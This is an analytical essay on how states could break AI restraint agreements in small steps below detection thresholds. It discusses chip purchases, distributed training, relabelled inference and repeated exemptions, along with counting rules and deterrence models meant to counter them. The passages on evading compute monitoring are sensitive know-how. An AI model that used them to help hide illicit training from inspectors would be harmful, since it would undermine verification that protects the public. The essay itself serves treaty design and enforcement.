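# Incremental defection below detection thresholds in AI restraint agreements

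## The bargain, the withdrawal rule and the problem of small steps

Incremental defection means breaking an agreement in steps that are each too small or too unclear to trigger the penalty. The problem is familiar from arms control and diplomacy generally. It takes a particular form in proposals to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them rest on a trade. One side supplies something valuable, such as computing power or access to AI services, and in return the other does not build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems.

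An agreement of this type is an inducement regime. The provider is the state or coalition that supplies the benefits, the recipient is the state that holds back to get them, and revocation is the withdrawal of the benefits, in whole or in part, after a breach. A recipient that wants both the benefits and the forbidden capability has a reason to move towards the capability in small steps that never give the provider cause to revoke. If it gets far enough, it can attempt a breakout, in which it abandons the restraint, openly or covertly, and builds the capability.

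Whether a recipient gains by creeping depends heavily on the withdrawal rule, which sets how much of its benefits it loses for a given amount of deviation. The rule needs a countable quantity, and for AI the usual candidates are training and hardware. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is an amount of equipment with the same processing speed as one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. A threshold is the measured level above which the agreement treats conduct as a breach. Neither unit measures what a finished system can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements describes training computation as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

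### A draft with numbers in it

A draft treaty from 2025 illustrates possible terms. It aims to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. No member could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than near-state-of-the-art training runs used in August 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a member would have to report the run in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Members could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

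A second limit applies to hardware. Members would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered is too slow to be much use for a forbidden run. Members would submit their registers within 120 days and update them at least every 90 days. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and the United States and China would each check the results with their own intelligence services.

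In return, members could keep using AI chips and running existing AI services under supervision. The technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to outsiders denied by default. Members would therefore benefit mostly from access that outsiders lack. The drafters modelled their preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers the peaceful uses of nuclear technology to all its parties.

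The draft is much less exact about how the benefits end. An executive council, made up at first of only the United States and China, decides whether a member has violated the agreement. It may then require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews each one against that standard, but the draft has no fixed scale that matches responses to sizes of violation. The council would have the same options for an excess of 20 chips as for an excess of 20,000, and would have to judge which response fits. It also acts by consensus, so either founding member could apparently block a finding against itself.

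### What governments have actually agreed

No inducement regime for AI appears to be in force as of December 2026. Diplomacy between the United States and China comes closest. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, would not restrain AI innovation in either country, and do not amount to arms control.

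When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The supplier can withdraw this benefit, but the understandings with Beijing do not make it conditional on restraint in AI development.

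Other agreements signed in 2026 concern cooperation or supply chains. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Such a group could in principle become a provider, but for now it focuses on theft, smuggling and disruption, and President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Evidence on how a withdrawal rule would perform therefore has to come from formal models, draft treaties and the record of arms control and nuclear safeguards.

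### Salami tactics

Diplomats and strategists have long called this gradual manoeuvre salami tactics. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) models when it succeeds. It traces the term at least to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger slices of their own party. The economist Thomas Schelling adapted the idea to the Cold War.

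In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling begins with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not yet count as being "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, with no more of him under water than before. He starts to wade, at first no deeper. Then he goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out because he moves back and forth. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

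The child's latest move never differs enough from the one before it to be worth a fight. The parents compare each position with the last one they accepted, so their baseline keeps moving. A recipient whose hardware count drifts a little above and below the permitted level can honestly make the child's argument about averages, and a cheat will make it in the same words.

Schelling's explanation is that nobody can define a commitment in exact detail, and that enforcing one is burdensome. Even people who guard their rights jealously overlook a minor transgression because a lawsuit costs too much. A country does not start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An adversary can exploit this by probing, for example by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. If not, it carries on or does more, and the incident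 becomes a precedent.

The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had played this game in Cuba for a long time without seeing that American patience there was finite. He also thought a defender could discourage small challenges by sometimes reacting unpredictably when it did not have to, much as an occasional booby trap placed at random can stand in for a reliable tripwire. This is an argument for leaving a withdrawal rule vague, as the 2025 draft does. But the analogy fails where measurement is poor, because a booby trap catches only people who have crossed the line, while a provider that reacts unpredictably to uncertain estimates will sometimes punish a recipient that has not. Schelling insisted that a threat works only with a credible assurance that good behaviour will avert it, and each mistaken revocation weakens that assurance.

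He also recorded a case in which cutting off supplies worked. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and their command had announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. Truman had two advantages that a provider of computing power may lack: the French army depended entirely on American supplies, and it was obvious whether the army had left.

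### An invented recipient

In a hypothetical example, a recipient declares 100,000 H100-equivalents. Every quarter the provider estimates how many more the recipient has added without declaring them, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) of 1,000. The recipient can add 500 H100-equivalents a quarter.

Suppose first that the recipient adds nothing. The provider's estimate will still rarely be zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate will be within 1,000 of zero in about two quarters out of three, and more than 2,000 away in about one out of twenty. Suppose also that the provider finds a breach whenever its estimate exceeds 2,000, a threshold chosen only for illustration. In about 2.3% of quarters, the provider will then raise a false alarm, which is a finding of breach against a recipient that has complied.

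If the recipient does add 500, the random error needs to reach only 1,500 to push the estimate over the threshold, which has about a 6.7% chance of happening in any one quarter. This is the detection probability, the chance that the rule produces a finding when a breach of a given size has taken place. Repeating the step every quarter for two years adds 4,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

A step of 500 H100-equivalents is only half a percent of the declared stock and half of one standard error, but at the speeds the 2025 treaty's drafters assumed, it would reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. With 4,000 H100-equivalents, it would take about three days. Drafters who set a threshold by what instruments can detect may therefore let through more chips than the agreement can withstand.

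### Hidden, ambiguous and tolerated steps

Those 500 chips can escape revocation for quite different reasons, and what a drafter can do about them depends on the reason.

A hidden step is one that the provider does not see, because the chips sit in an unregistered building and their number falls within the error of the estimate. The remedy is better measurement. If the standard error were 100 instead of 1,000, an addition of 500 would stand out clearly. MIRI lists several methods, including inspectors who count chips on site, chips that confirm their rough location by how long their signals take to reach known servers, and checks on power draw and network traffic. All of these have limits. A well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a present-day chip and fake its location, and indirect signs such as power draw are hard to rely on against someone who sets out to mislead. According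 to the 2025 draft treaty, intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is uncertain whether they could locate one of 1,000, and the draft expects real difficulty below 100. A provider could try to make up for poor measurement with a harsher penalty, but that penalty would also apply to false alarms.

An ambiguous step is one that the provider sees but that has an innocent explanation. Inspectors find the 500 chips in a warehouse, and the recipient explains that they are replacements for failed units and that the paperwork is late. A better instrument would not help, because everyone already knows the exact number. The agreement needs a rule of evidence that settles who has to prove what and by when. The 2025 draft contains a few such rules. It counts a broken or surplus chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction,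 so a recipient could not offset new chips against old ones that it only says are dead. A member that receives a query has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. Unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. Counting rules, which specify what to add together, remove some other excuses. Presumptions like these will sometimes go against an honest recipient with bad records.

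When a step is tolerated, nobody disputes the facts. The recipient has 500 chips too many and no excuse, but the provider does nothing because the only penalty at hand is to end the whole supply. That would hurt the provider too, and it might release the recipient from its restraint altogether. The breach is like Schelling's example of a lawsuit that is not worth bringing. Better measurement may even do harm, because it adds to the breaches that the provider has visibly let pass. The provider lacks a penalty small enough to use over 500 chips. Extra monitoring, the mildest response listed in the 2025 draft, might qualify. Schelling also remarks that landlords rarely throw a tenant out by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well, if more slowly, and is less likely to start a fight. The provider can likewise use its control of the supply to apply pressure gradually,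 as the recipient does with its small breaches.

The same step can change from one kind into another. A probe is ambiguous at first because the party responsible can call it an accident. Once it has passed without challenge, it becomes a precedent, and the provider already tolerates the next step of that size. If inspectors discover a hidden stock of 4,000 chips after two years, the provider has to judge the explanation offered for it while also finding a response it is willing to carry out.

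## The small steps open to a recipient and what must be counted together

Every limit applies to some unit, such as a purchase, a building, a training run or a request for permission. A recipient that wants more than the limit allows can divide its activity into more units, each within the limit. Drafters therefore have to decide, for each limit, which items to count together. They need to group enough items to prevent salami tactics, but not so many that universities and hospitals come under the same suspicion as a secret weapons programme.

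### Buying chips gradually

The hypothetical recipient with 100,000 H100-equivalents added 500 a quarter. If the agreement required a report only for single purchases above 600, the recipient would never have to file one, although its total stock would grow by 2,000 a year.

The usual remedy is for the provider to add up all purchases within a set time window and compare the total with a limit. If the limit were 1,000 in any twelve months, for example, the recipient's third purchase would exceed it. If the count instead restarted every January, the recipient could buy 1,000 in December and another 1,000 a month later without exceeding the limit. A window that moves forward day by day would include both purchases.

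However, every window drops old purchases from the sum. A recipient that buys 250 a quarter never exceeds 1,000 in any twelve months, but after ten years it has 10,000 more than it started with. Windows therefore suit limits on the rate of buying, but limiting the total stock requires cumulative accounting, which means judging the sum of deviations since a fixed starting point.

The sum is also accurate only if the list of buyers is complete. Ministries, state companies and private firms may all buy for the same project, and a recipient can rent computing power from a cloud company instead of buying chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to fill the gaps. Cloud companies could identify customers who have access to more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks identify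 theirs under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also keep a database of large clusters, listing each one's size and owner. Erben and colleagues doubt that current EU law gives anyone the authority to demand the cloud companies' data, so a treaty would have to create it.

### Spreading hardware over many sites

A recipient that spreads its hardware over sites below the 2025 draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents can increase the total amount it uses on one task, which a limit on each site does not measure. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simulator to estimate that such sites could together exceed the training limit, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

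The drafters had foreseen part of the problem and defined a cluster to include chips in one place, chips in separate machines with links faster than 25 gigabits per second, and chips networked to perform workloads together. The treaty therefore already prohibited training across many small sites. But MIRI acknowledged in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that this prohibition was hard to enforce, because the owner of a discovered site could deny that it was part of anything larger. Discovery would then change the step from hidden to ambiguous, in the terms of the previous section.

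If sites are counted by common owner, the provider has to prove only that the same organisation controls two sites, not that both worked on the same model. Existing AI rules already take control into account for other purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places extra duties on large developers, and a developer's size includes its affiliates' revenue, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the coordinator of a consortium is usually responsible for a model that the members build together.

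Ownership records can be false or missing, so Rahman would tighten the limit on single sites too. He says every registration limit proposed or enacted so far measures only processing speed. Chips of equal speed can differ greatly in memory, and memory determines how large a model a site can hold. He would therefore add a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. An owner would have to register a site that exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory. MIRI, where Rahman works and whose staff wrote the draft treaty, has adopted the change.

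Rahman and his institute agree that it would make an evader use about five times as many sites, but they differ on cost. Rahman estimates that the cost would rise by roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's post says that it nearly doubles. A determined state could pay either amount. The larger benefit probably comes from the extra sites, since each needs purchases, staff and a building, any of which may lead to its discovery.

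### How well the countermeasures work against a state

Rahman compares six countermeasures. The ratings are his own judgement, since nobody has tried any of them against an operation of this kind.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
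| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

For an inducement regime the ratings against states matter most, and none is higher than medium.

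A chip registry would record who holds each chip, every transfer and every retirement. It works well against scattered hardware because scattering is inefficient, so the evader needs more chips in total, all of them missing from the registry. If chips also reported their location, the authorities would be alerted when a large number stopped reporting at once. But today's chips lack this function, and manufacturers cannot retrofit it to many of them, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. MIRI's proposed agreement would start by finding and tracking a very large share of existing chips. The registry would also give the provider the running total it needs to guard against gradual purchases.

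Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. An operation with many sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. But he gives the method a low rating against states, because a programme run by one country has trouble reaching insiders in another country's secret project. A provider could offer them money and refuge, but the recipient can threaten their families.

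Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Evidence from one site may expose the rest of the network, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across all suspected sites. His precedent is the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, which he puts at 18 a year. He would supplement challenge inspections with ordinary intelligence work, including audits of organisations that may have made undisclosed purchases.

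MIRI concludes that these methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman is more cautious about states. He thinks no single conventional tool would defeat a determined state, but that the whole set would make monitoring possible again. Several of the methods work better against larger operations, which involve more spending, staff and sites, so discovery is probably least likely for a run only slightly above the training limit.

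Rahman's estimates go far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The main efficiency figures come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), divided among at most 16 groups of machines. He extends them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of groups. The largest published run that used the relevant method took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the draft treaty's limit. He considers his conclusion that such training can cross the proposed limits robust, but calls the exact values substantially uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Some of his assumptions favour the evader, such as an ample supply of fresh training data and a willingness to run an illegal operation for two years. Others are pessimistic about how well the method performs at scale, and the method is improving. Drafters have good reason to count sites together,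 but they should not rely on cost estimates like these to set a number in a treaty.

### Dividing development into stages or derived models

Developers rarely produce a model in one run. After a long first stage called pre-training, they adjust the model with further data (fine-tuning), reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning) or merge it with another model. Each step adds to the total computation that has gone into the model and its ancestors, but a limit on single runs does not restrict that total. The draft treaty, as Rahman describes it, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning. If each round were counted separately, ten rounds at that limit would add as much computation as the largest permitted pre-training run.

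Counting by model lineage closes the gap, because each model's total includes the computation used to train the models it was built from. California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses a version of this rule. According to both the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that figure covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one long run into several short ones.

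The EU rules are more detailed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on enforcing the Act treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model. The developer has to estimate the total before training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must still track the total for as long as the model exists, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. A treaty would need a similar duty, since a model may cross the threshold during a small late stage that nobody thought worth reporting.

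The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If it merges several models, the training of each one counts. The developer may leave out computation for safety tests, experiments that only taught its staff something, publicly available training data, and auxiliary models that help train the main one. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older parent model, it may also leave out the parent's training.

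The exception for distillation could cause problems in an inducement regime. The provider may supply AI services far more advanced than anything the recipient is allowed to build, and the recipient could train its own models on the answers. The Commission's method would count the compute used to produce private answers and train on them, but not the much larger amount used to develop the provider's model. Counting that compute in full would immediately put every model trained this way over the limit, including harmless ones. It may be simpler to require approval before anyone trains a model on the services' answers.

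Under the Commission's one-third rule, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The rule is relative because the same modification takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a similar proportion. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

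A one-third rule would work badly for a state recipient, though it makes sense in a market where the modifiers are independent. If three of the state's ministries modify the same model in turn, and each spends 30% of the original computation, no ministry exceeds the threshold, but the model has received 90% more training. The treaty should therefore require all modifications by anyone under the recipient's control to be counted together.

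Even a complete lineage total can miss important changes. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training worth about 2% of the original computation raised a small model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The gain was confined to one kind of task, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. But no workable rule on computation would have prevented the gain, and better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. California's legislators shared this worry and wrote in the findings of their bill, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks as well.

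### Presenting training as permitted work

A recipient could train models on its registered hardware and describe the work as the ordinary AI service that the draft treaty permits. The computing time diverted to training would accumulate. A limit on hardware does not help, because the recipient has declared every chip, nor does a limit on training runs if the recipient never declares one. The provider therefore needs some measure of what the chips are doing.

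One candidate is an interconnect limit, a cap on the data that machines inside a data centre may send one another. Large-scale training usually runs on many machines, each working on different data. After every step, they must exchange large sets of corrections to keep their copies of the model in sync. Answering users' questions, known as inference, needs no such exchange between groups of machines, because each group can answer a question on its own.

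In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by a MIRI researcher, built a small version of an interconnect limit using two machines with two AI chips each. The machines exchanged an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during text inference. The researchers set one alarm at 1 megabyte per second and another at 2 gigabytes per hour, then tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still far larger than inference traffic and set off the alarm.

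The hourly total includes short bursts that the rate limit could miss because they fell between the monitor's readings, which were 15 seconds apart. The total is also the stricter limit for steady traffic, since 1 megabyte per second adds up to 3.6 gigabytes in an hour.

Limits this strict can flag honest users. In the experiment, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, safely below the rate limit. But a busy image service that sustained that peak for an hour would send about 2.5 gigabytes and trigger the hourly alarm. Loading a permitted model onto the machines also exceeds the rate limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the rules could allow rare bursts, or that models could first pass through a server that the inspecting side trusts.

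The mechanism is a long way from use in a treaty. The prototype is software that runs on the recipient's own machines, and its builders call it trivial to deceive. Production systems use far more chips and may generate more traffic. A more basic difficulty is that the experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference with a small amount of conventional training. The cap also does not restrict training that fits inside one group of machines. For now, interconnect limits look most useful as an extra check on large pre-training runs, alongside the limits on speed and memory. They differ from the caps on internet bandwidth that Rahman rejects, which would burden the general public as well as registered data centres.

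### Asking for repeated exemptions

A recipient could ask the draft treaty's technical body for one exception after another, each with a respectable purpose such as medical research. Each approval would add to the total hardware or computation in use under exceptions, but officials who judge each request on its own merits will not see that total. In a hypothetical case, six approvals of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each would total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the largest run the treaty permits.

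The matching rule caps the total of all exceptions within a time window. Exempted computation should also stay in the ordinary totals, marked as approved. Otherwise an exempted medical model could become the starting point for an unexempted one, and the computation used to train the first would not be counted toward the second.

Under EU rules, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. A developer that contests this must wait six months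 before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. These rules discourage repeated requests about the same model, but they do not limit how many models a developer can make requests about, so a treaty would have to add the ceiling.

### A clause against splitting

Specific counting rules cover the forms of division that drafters have thought of. To cover the others, drafters could borrow from American banking law. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks must add together transactions that they know one person has made on the same day. A separate provision makes it an offence to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is lawful. Rahman makes the same comparison and expects auditors to be able to detect split purchases of AI hardware much as they detect split payments.

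Banking law thus adds amounts together automatically and also bans dividing them for the purpose of staying below a limit. A treaty could do the same. The ban might read: "Purchases, sites, training runs, derived models and requests for exemption count as one if the recipient divided them to stay below a limit."

Purpose is hard to prove against a foreign government, which will not hand over its internal correspondence. The clause would work better if it presumed that items under the same control, within the same twelve months and for the same project count as one, unless the recipient shows an independent reason for dividing them. A cluster of reports just below the limit could support a finding of purpose, though honest buyers also have reason to stay below it to avoid paperwork. Proof of a deliberate split could still affect the size of the response, because the recipient could no longer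 claim the split was an accident.

### What wider counting costs honest users

Suppose a university has ten laboratories, each with 12 H100-equivalents. If the limit is 16 per site, the university has nothing to register. If chips with a common owner are counted together, it has 120, and the draft treaty would require it to move all of them to a monitored facility. In a country where the government pays for most universities and hospitals, a literal reading of "common owner" could combine the entire public sector's chips into one cluster. Drafters can avoid this by grouping chips according to who decides how they are used rather than who paid for them.

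The other rules differ in how much of a burden they impose. The memory limit should affect few people, since a standard server with eight AI chips has about 640 gigabytes, half the proposed limit. Lineage counting is more burdensome. When a developer merges two models, their computation is added together but their capabilities do not rise in proportion, so the rule may discourage a useful and common technique, as Erben and colleagues warn. Record-keeping also falls hardest on small organisations. Pistillo and colleagues see sparing small companies and academics as an advantage of high computation thresholds, and adding computation together aggressively would erode that advantage.

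Erben and colleagues propose a compromise in which everything that directly updates the final model counts by default, but developers need not track in detail minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. The operations must share one allowance, because a separate 20% for each would put no upper limit on the uncounted amount. The true total can still be 1.25 times the counted one. They defend the allowance as comparable to measurement error. Across 23 pairs of estimates, those based on hardware use differed from those based on the model's design by a factor of 1.4 on average. Such a discrepancy matters little for a law meant to identify the very largest models, but it matters more where a country can lose its supply of computing power because of a finding.

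How much this burden matters depends on what happens when someone crosses a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues describe a computation threshold as a filter that should prompt closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A treaty could use its widest count to decide who has to answer questions and a narrower one to decide when to revoke benefits. The university would then file a return and perhaps receive an inspector, and its government would risk losing benefits only if nobody could explain what the 120 chips were doing.

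## Which small steps the threat of revocation deters

Counting rules give the provider a total, but the provider must also be willing to act on it, and the recipient must expect the provider to do so.

### Why a provider may let every step pass

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of 500 chips does the provider a harm of h = 1, and that the side effects of revocation would do it a harm of C = 5. No single step is worth punishing, because C exceeds h. Eight steps do a harm of 8, which is more than C, but a provider that weighs each step separately never revokes. In general, such a provider will tolerate n steps even when their total harm, nh, is greater than C.

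This argument fails if the provider can commit itself to judging the total. It would then revoke at the sixth step, when the harm since the starting date first exceeds 5, and a recipient that believed this would stop after the fifth. But the commitment is hard to keep. By the sixth step the earlier harm has already happened, and cutting off computing power may not undo it. The provider would again lose 5 by revoking over a further harm of 1, and can easily justify a new starting date to itself. The threat becomes credible if the provider would also lose something by backing down, for example because suspension is automatic and the provider would have to vote in public to stop it.

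*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who may cheat several times, and shows that the inspector also does better if it can commit to an announced strategy. In this example, a perfectly kept commitment to act on the total limits the provider's loss to roughly what it would lose from one revocation. The recipient can still take five steps without punishment, so deterring the first step requires something more.

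### Acting on what the provider expects next

A provider may have good reason to punish a nearly harmless step if it expects worse to follow. Maass includes this in the model behind *Salami Tactics*. He defines each small step as a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must either accept or try to reverse. The definition fits ambiguous and tolerated steps better than hidden ones, since a rival cannot decide whether to accept a change it has not noticed.

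In the model, a state takes something worth i from its rival. The rival expects further losses of x if it gives in. Retaliation costs it r and has a probability v of reversing the change and averting the later losses. The rival therefore gives in when

r > v(i + x).

The harm-against-cost argument is the special case in which the rival expects no further losses and retaliation always works. If the provider in the example expects seven more steps, i + x = 8. With a 50% chance of success, revocation saves the provider 4 on average, which is less than the cost of 5, so it gives in. With an 80% chance, revocation saves 6.4 on average, so the provider revokes at the first step. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how likely revocation is to remove the chips.

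The aggressor weighs its gains, including the further gains it hopes for, against the burden of taking the step and any punishment. From this calculation and the rival's, Maass derives five conditions that favour salami tactics: retaliation would be a heavy burden, the step is hard to reverse, taking the step is a light burden, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the aggressor expects further gains. An aggressor can try to reduce the rival's fear, as a recipient does when it describes every batch of undeclared chips as the last of the replacements.

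The United States took Florida from Spain in this way. President Madison sent an agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida, annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810, and took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except one, and President Monroe claimed that Jackson had acted without authority. Spain could not risk a war while its South American colonies were in revolt, so in 1819 it gave up Florida in return for a firm border with Spanish Mexico. In 1825 John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that border, told his envoy in Mexico to try to move it.

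Maass's other case, Russia's expansion into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, illustrates a second possibility in the model: the aggressor expects punishment but goes ahead because the punishment is unlikely to reverse the gain. Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. A recipient could likewise accept revocation because it would still keep the chips.

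These cases show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. Maass chose both because they fit the model closely, and both concern territory, where everyone could see what had changed hands. He does cite a finding by Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. He advises making the step itself harder and preparing punishments that hurt the punisher less, which lowers r. Deductions in proportion to the breach would be one example.

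*Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (2017) extends the argument about expectations with a model in which a defender worries that a challenger may turn out to be belligerent later. Under some conditions, even a very minor transgression serves as a test, because a challenger willing to commit it despite a threat of war probably has more dangerous intentions. The defender then has good reason to carry out the threat, even if it initially thought belligerence unlikely. Its fear can therefore benefit it by making the threat believable enough to deter the challenger.

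This is a strong reply to the harm-against-cost argument when a step has no innocent explanation, but a much weaker one when the step is ambiguous. If well-meaning recipients also lose track of 500 chips now and then, finding 500 missing is weak evidence of what a recipient will do next.

### Waiting for more evidence

A provider that acts on fear may punish a recipient that would have stopped on its own. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models the value of waiting. A challenger can launch a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will launch the small attack whatever the threat, then try to withdraw, but do not always succeed. Others respond to incentives. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, and can later secretly abandon that plan, which lowers its payoff by R.

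If imposing punishment harms all defenders equally, a defender's best plan that deters is to let the small attack pass and punish only the large one. The punishment is just big enough to cancel what a challenger would gain from both attacks, so challengers who respond to incentives never start. For example, suppose one challenger in five is committed, half of those fail to withdraw, and imposing the punishment gives the defender a loss of 1.5. Punishing the small attack would mean an average loss of 0.3, because the defender would have to punish every committed challenger. Waiting for the large attack halves this to 0.15. The defender will keep its word as long as R is at least 0.15.

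When defenders differ in how much they lose by punishing an attack, two patterns can arise. In a pooling equilibrium, strong and weak defenders both overlook the small attack. Levine and Ohanian call this leniency a sign of strength, because the threat to punish a large attack is believable enough to deter ordinary challengers from attacking at all. In a separating equilibrium, strong defenders punish the small attack to prove their strength, while weak ones let it pass. Challengers always launch the small attack to find out which type they face, then continue if the defender is weak and try to withdraw if it is strong.

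A large R favours the pooling equilibrium. This suggests that the provider in an inducement regime can tolerate some small steps if the agreement ensures that it would lose a lot by overlooking a large one. Without that commitment, tolerating small steps encourages the probing that occurs in the separating equilibrium.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Levine and Ohanian count Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus as a small attack by a challenger that wanted nothing more, and Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland as a small attack by a challenger that wanted more. But they base this on what each challenger did later, which the defender could not have known. They also treat Crimea as an attack that NATO let pass, while Maass treats the 2014 sanctions as retaliation. The model also fits salami tactics imperfectly. It has one small attack, which the defender sees clearly, followed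 by a recognisably larger one. A recipient that adds 500 chips a quarter may never make a larger move, and its stock grows while the defender waits for one.

Whether a provider punishes a small breach also depends on its other relationships. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) shows that a state with limited resources and several challengers may need to concede in one place to deter in others. For the same reason, a provider with ten recipients could reasonably overlook a small breach by one, though the other nine will be watching how it responds.

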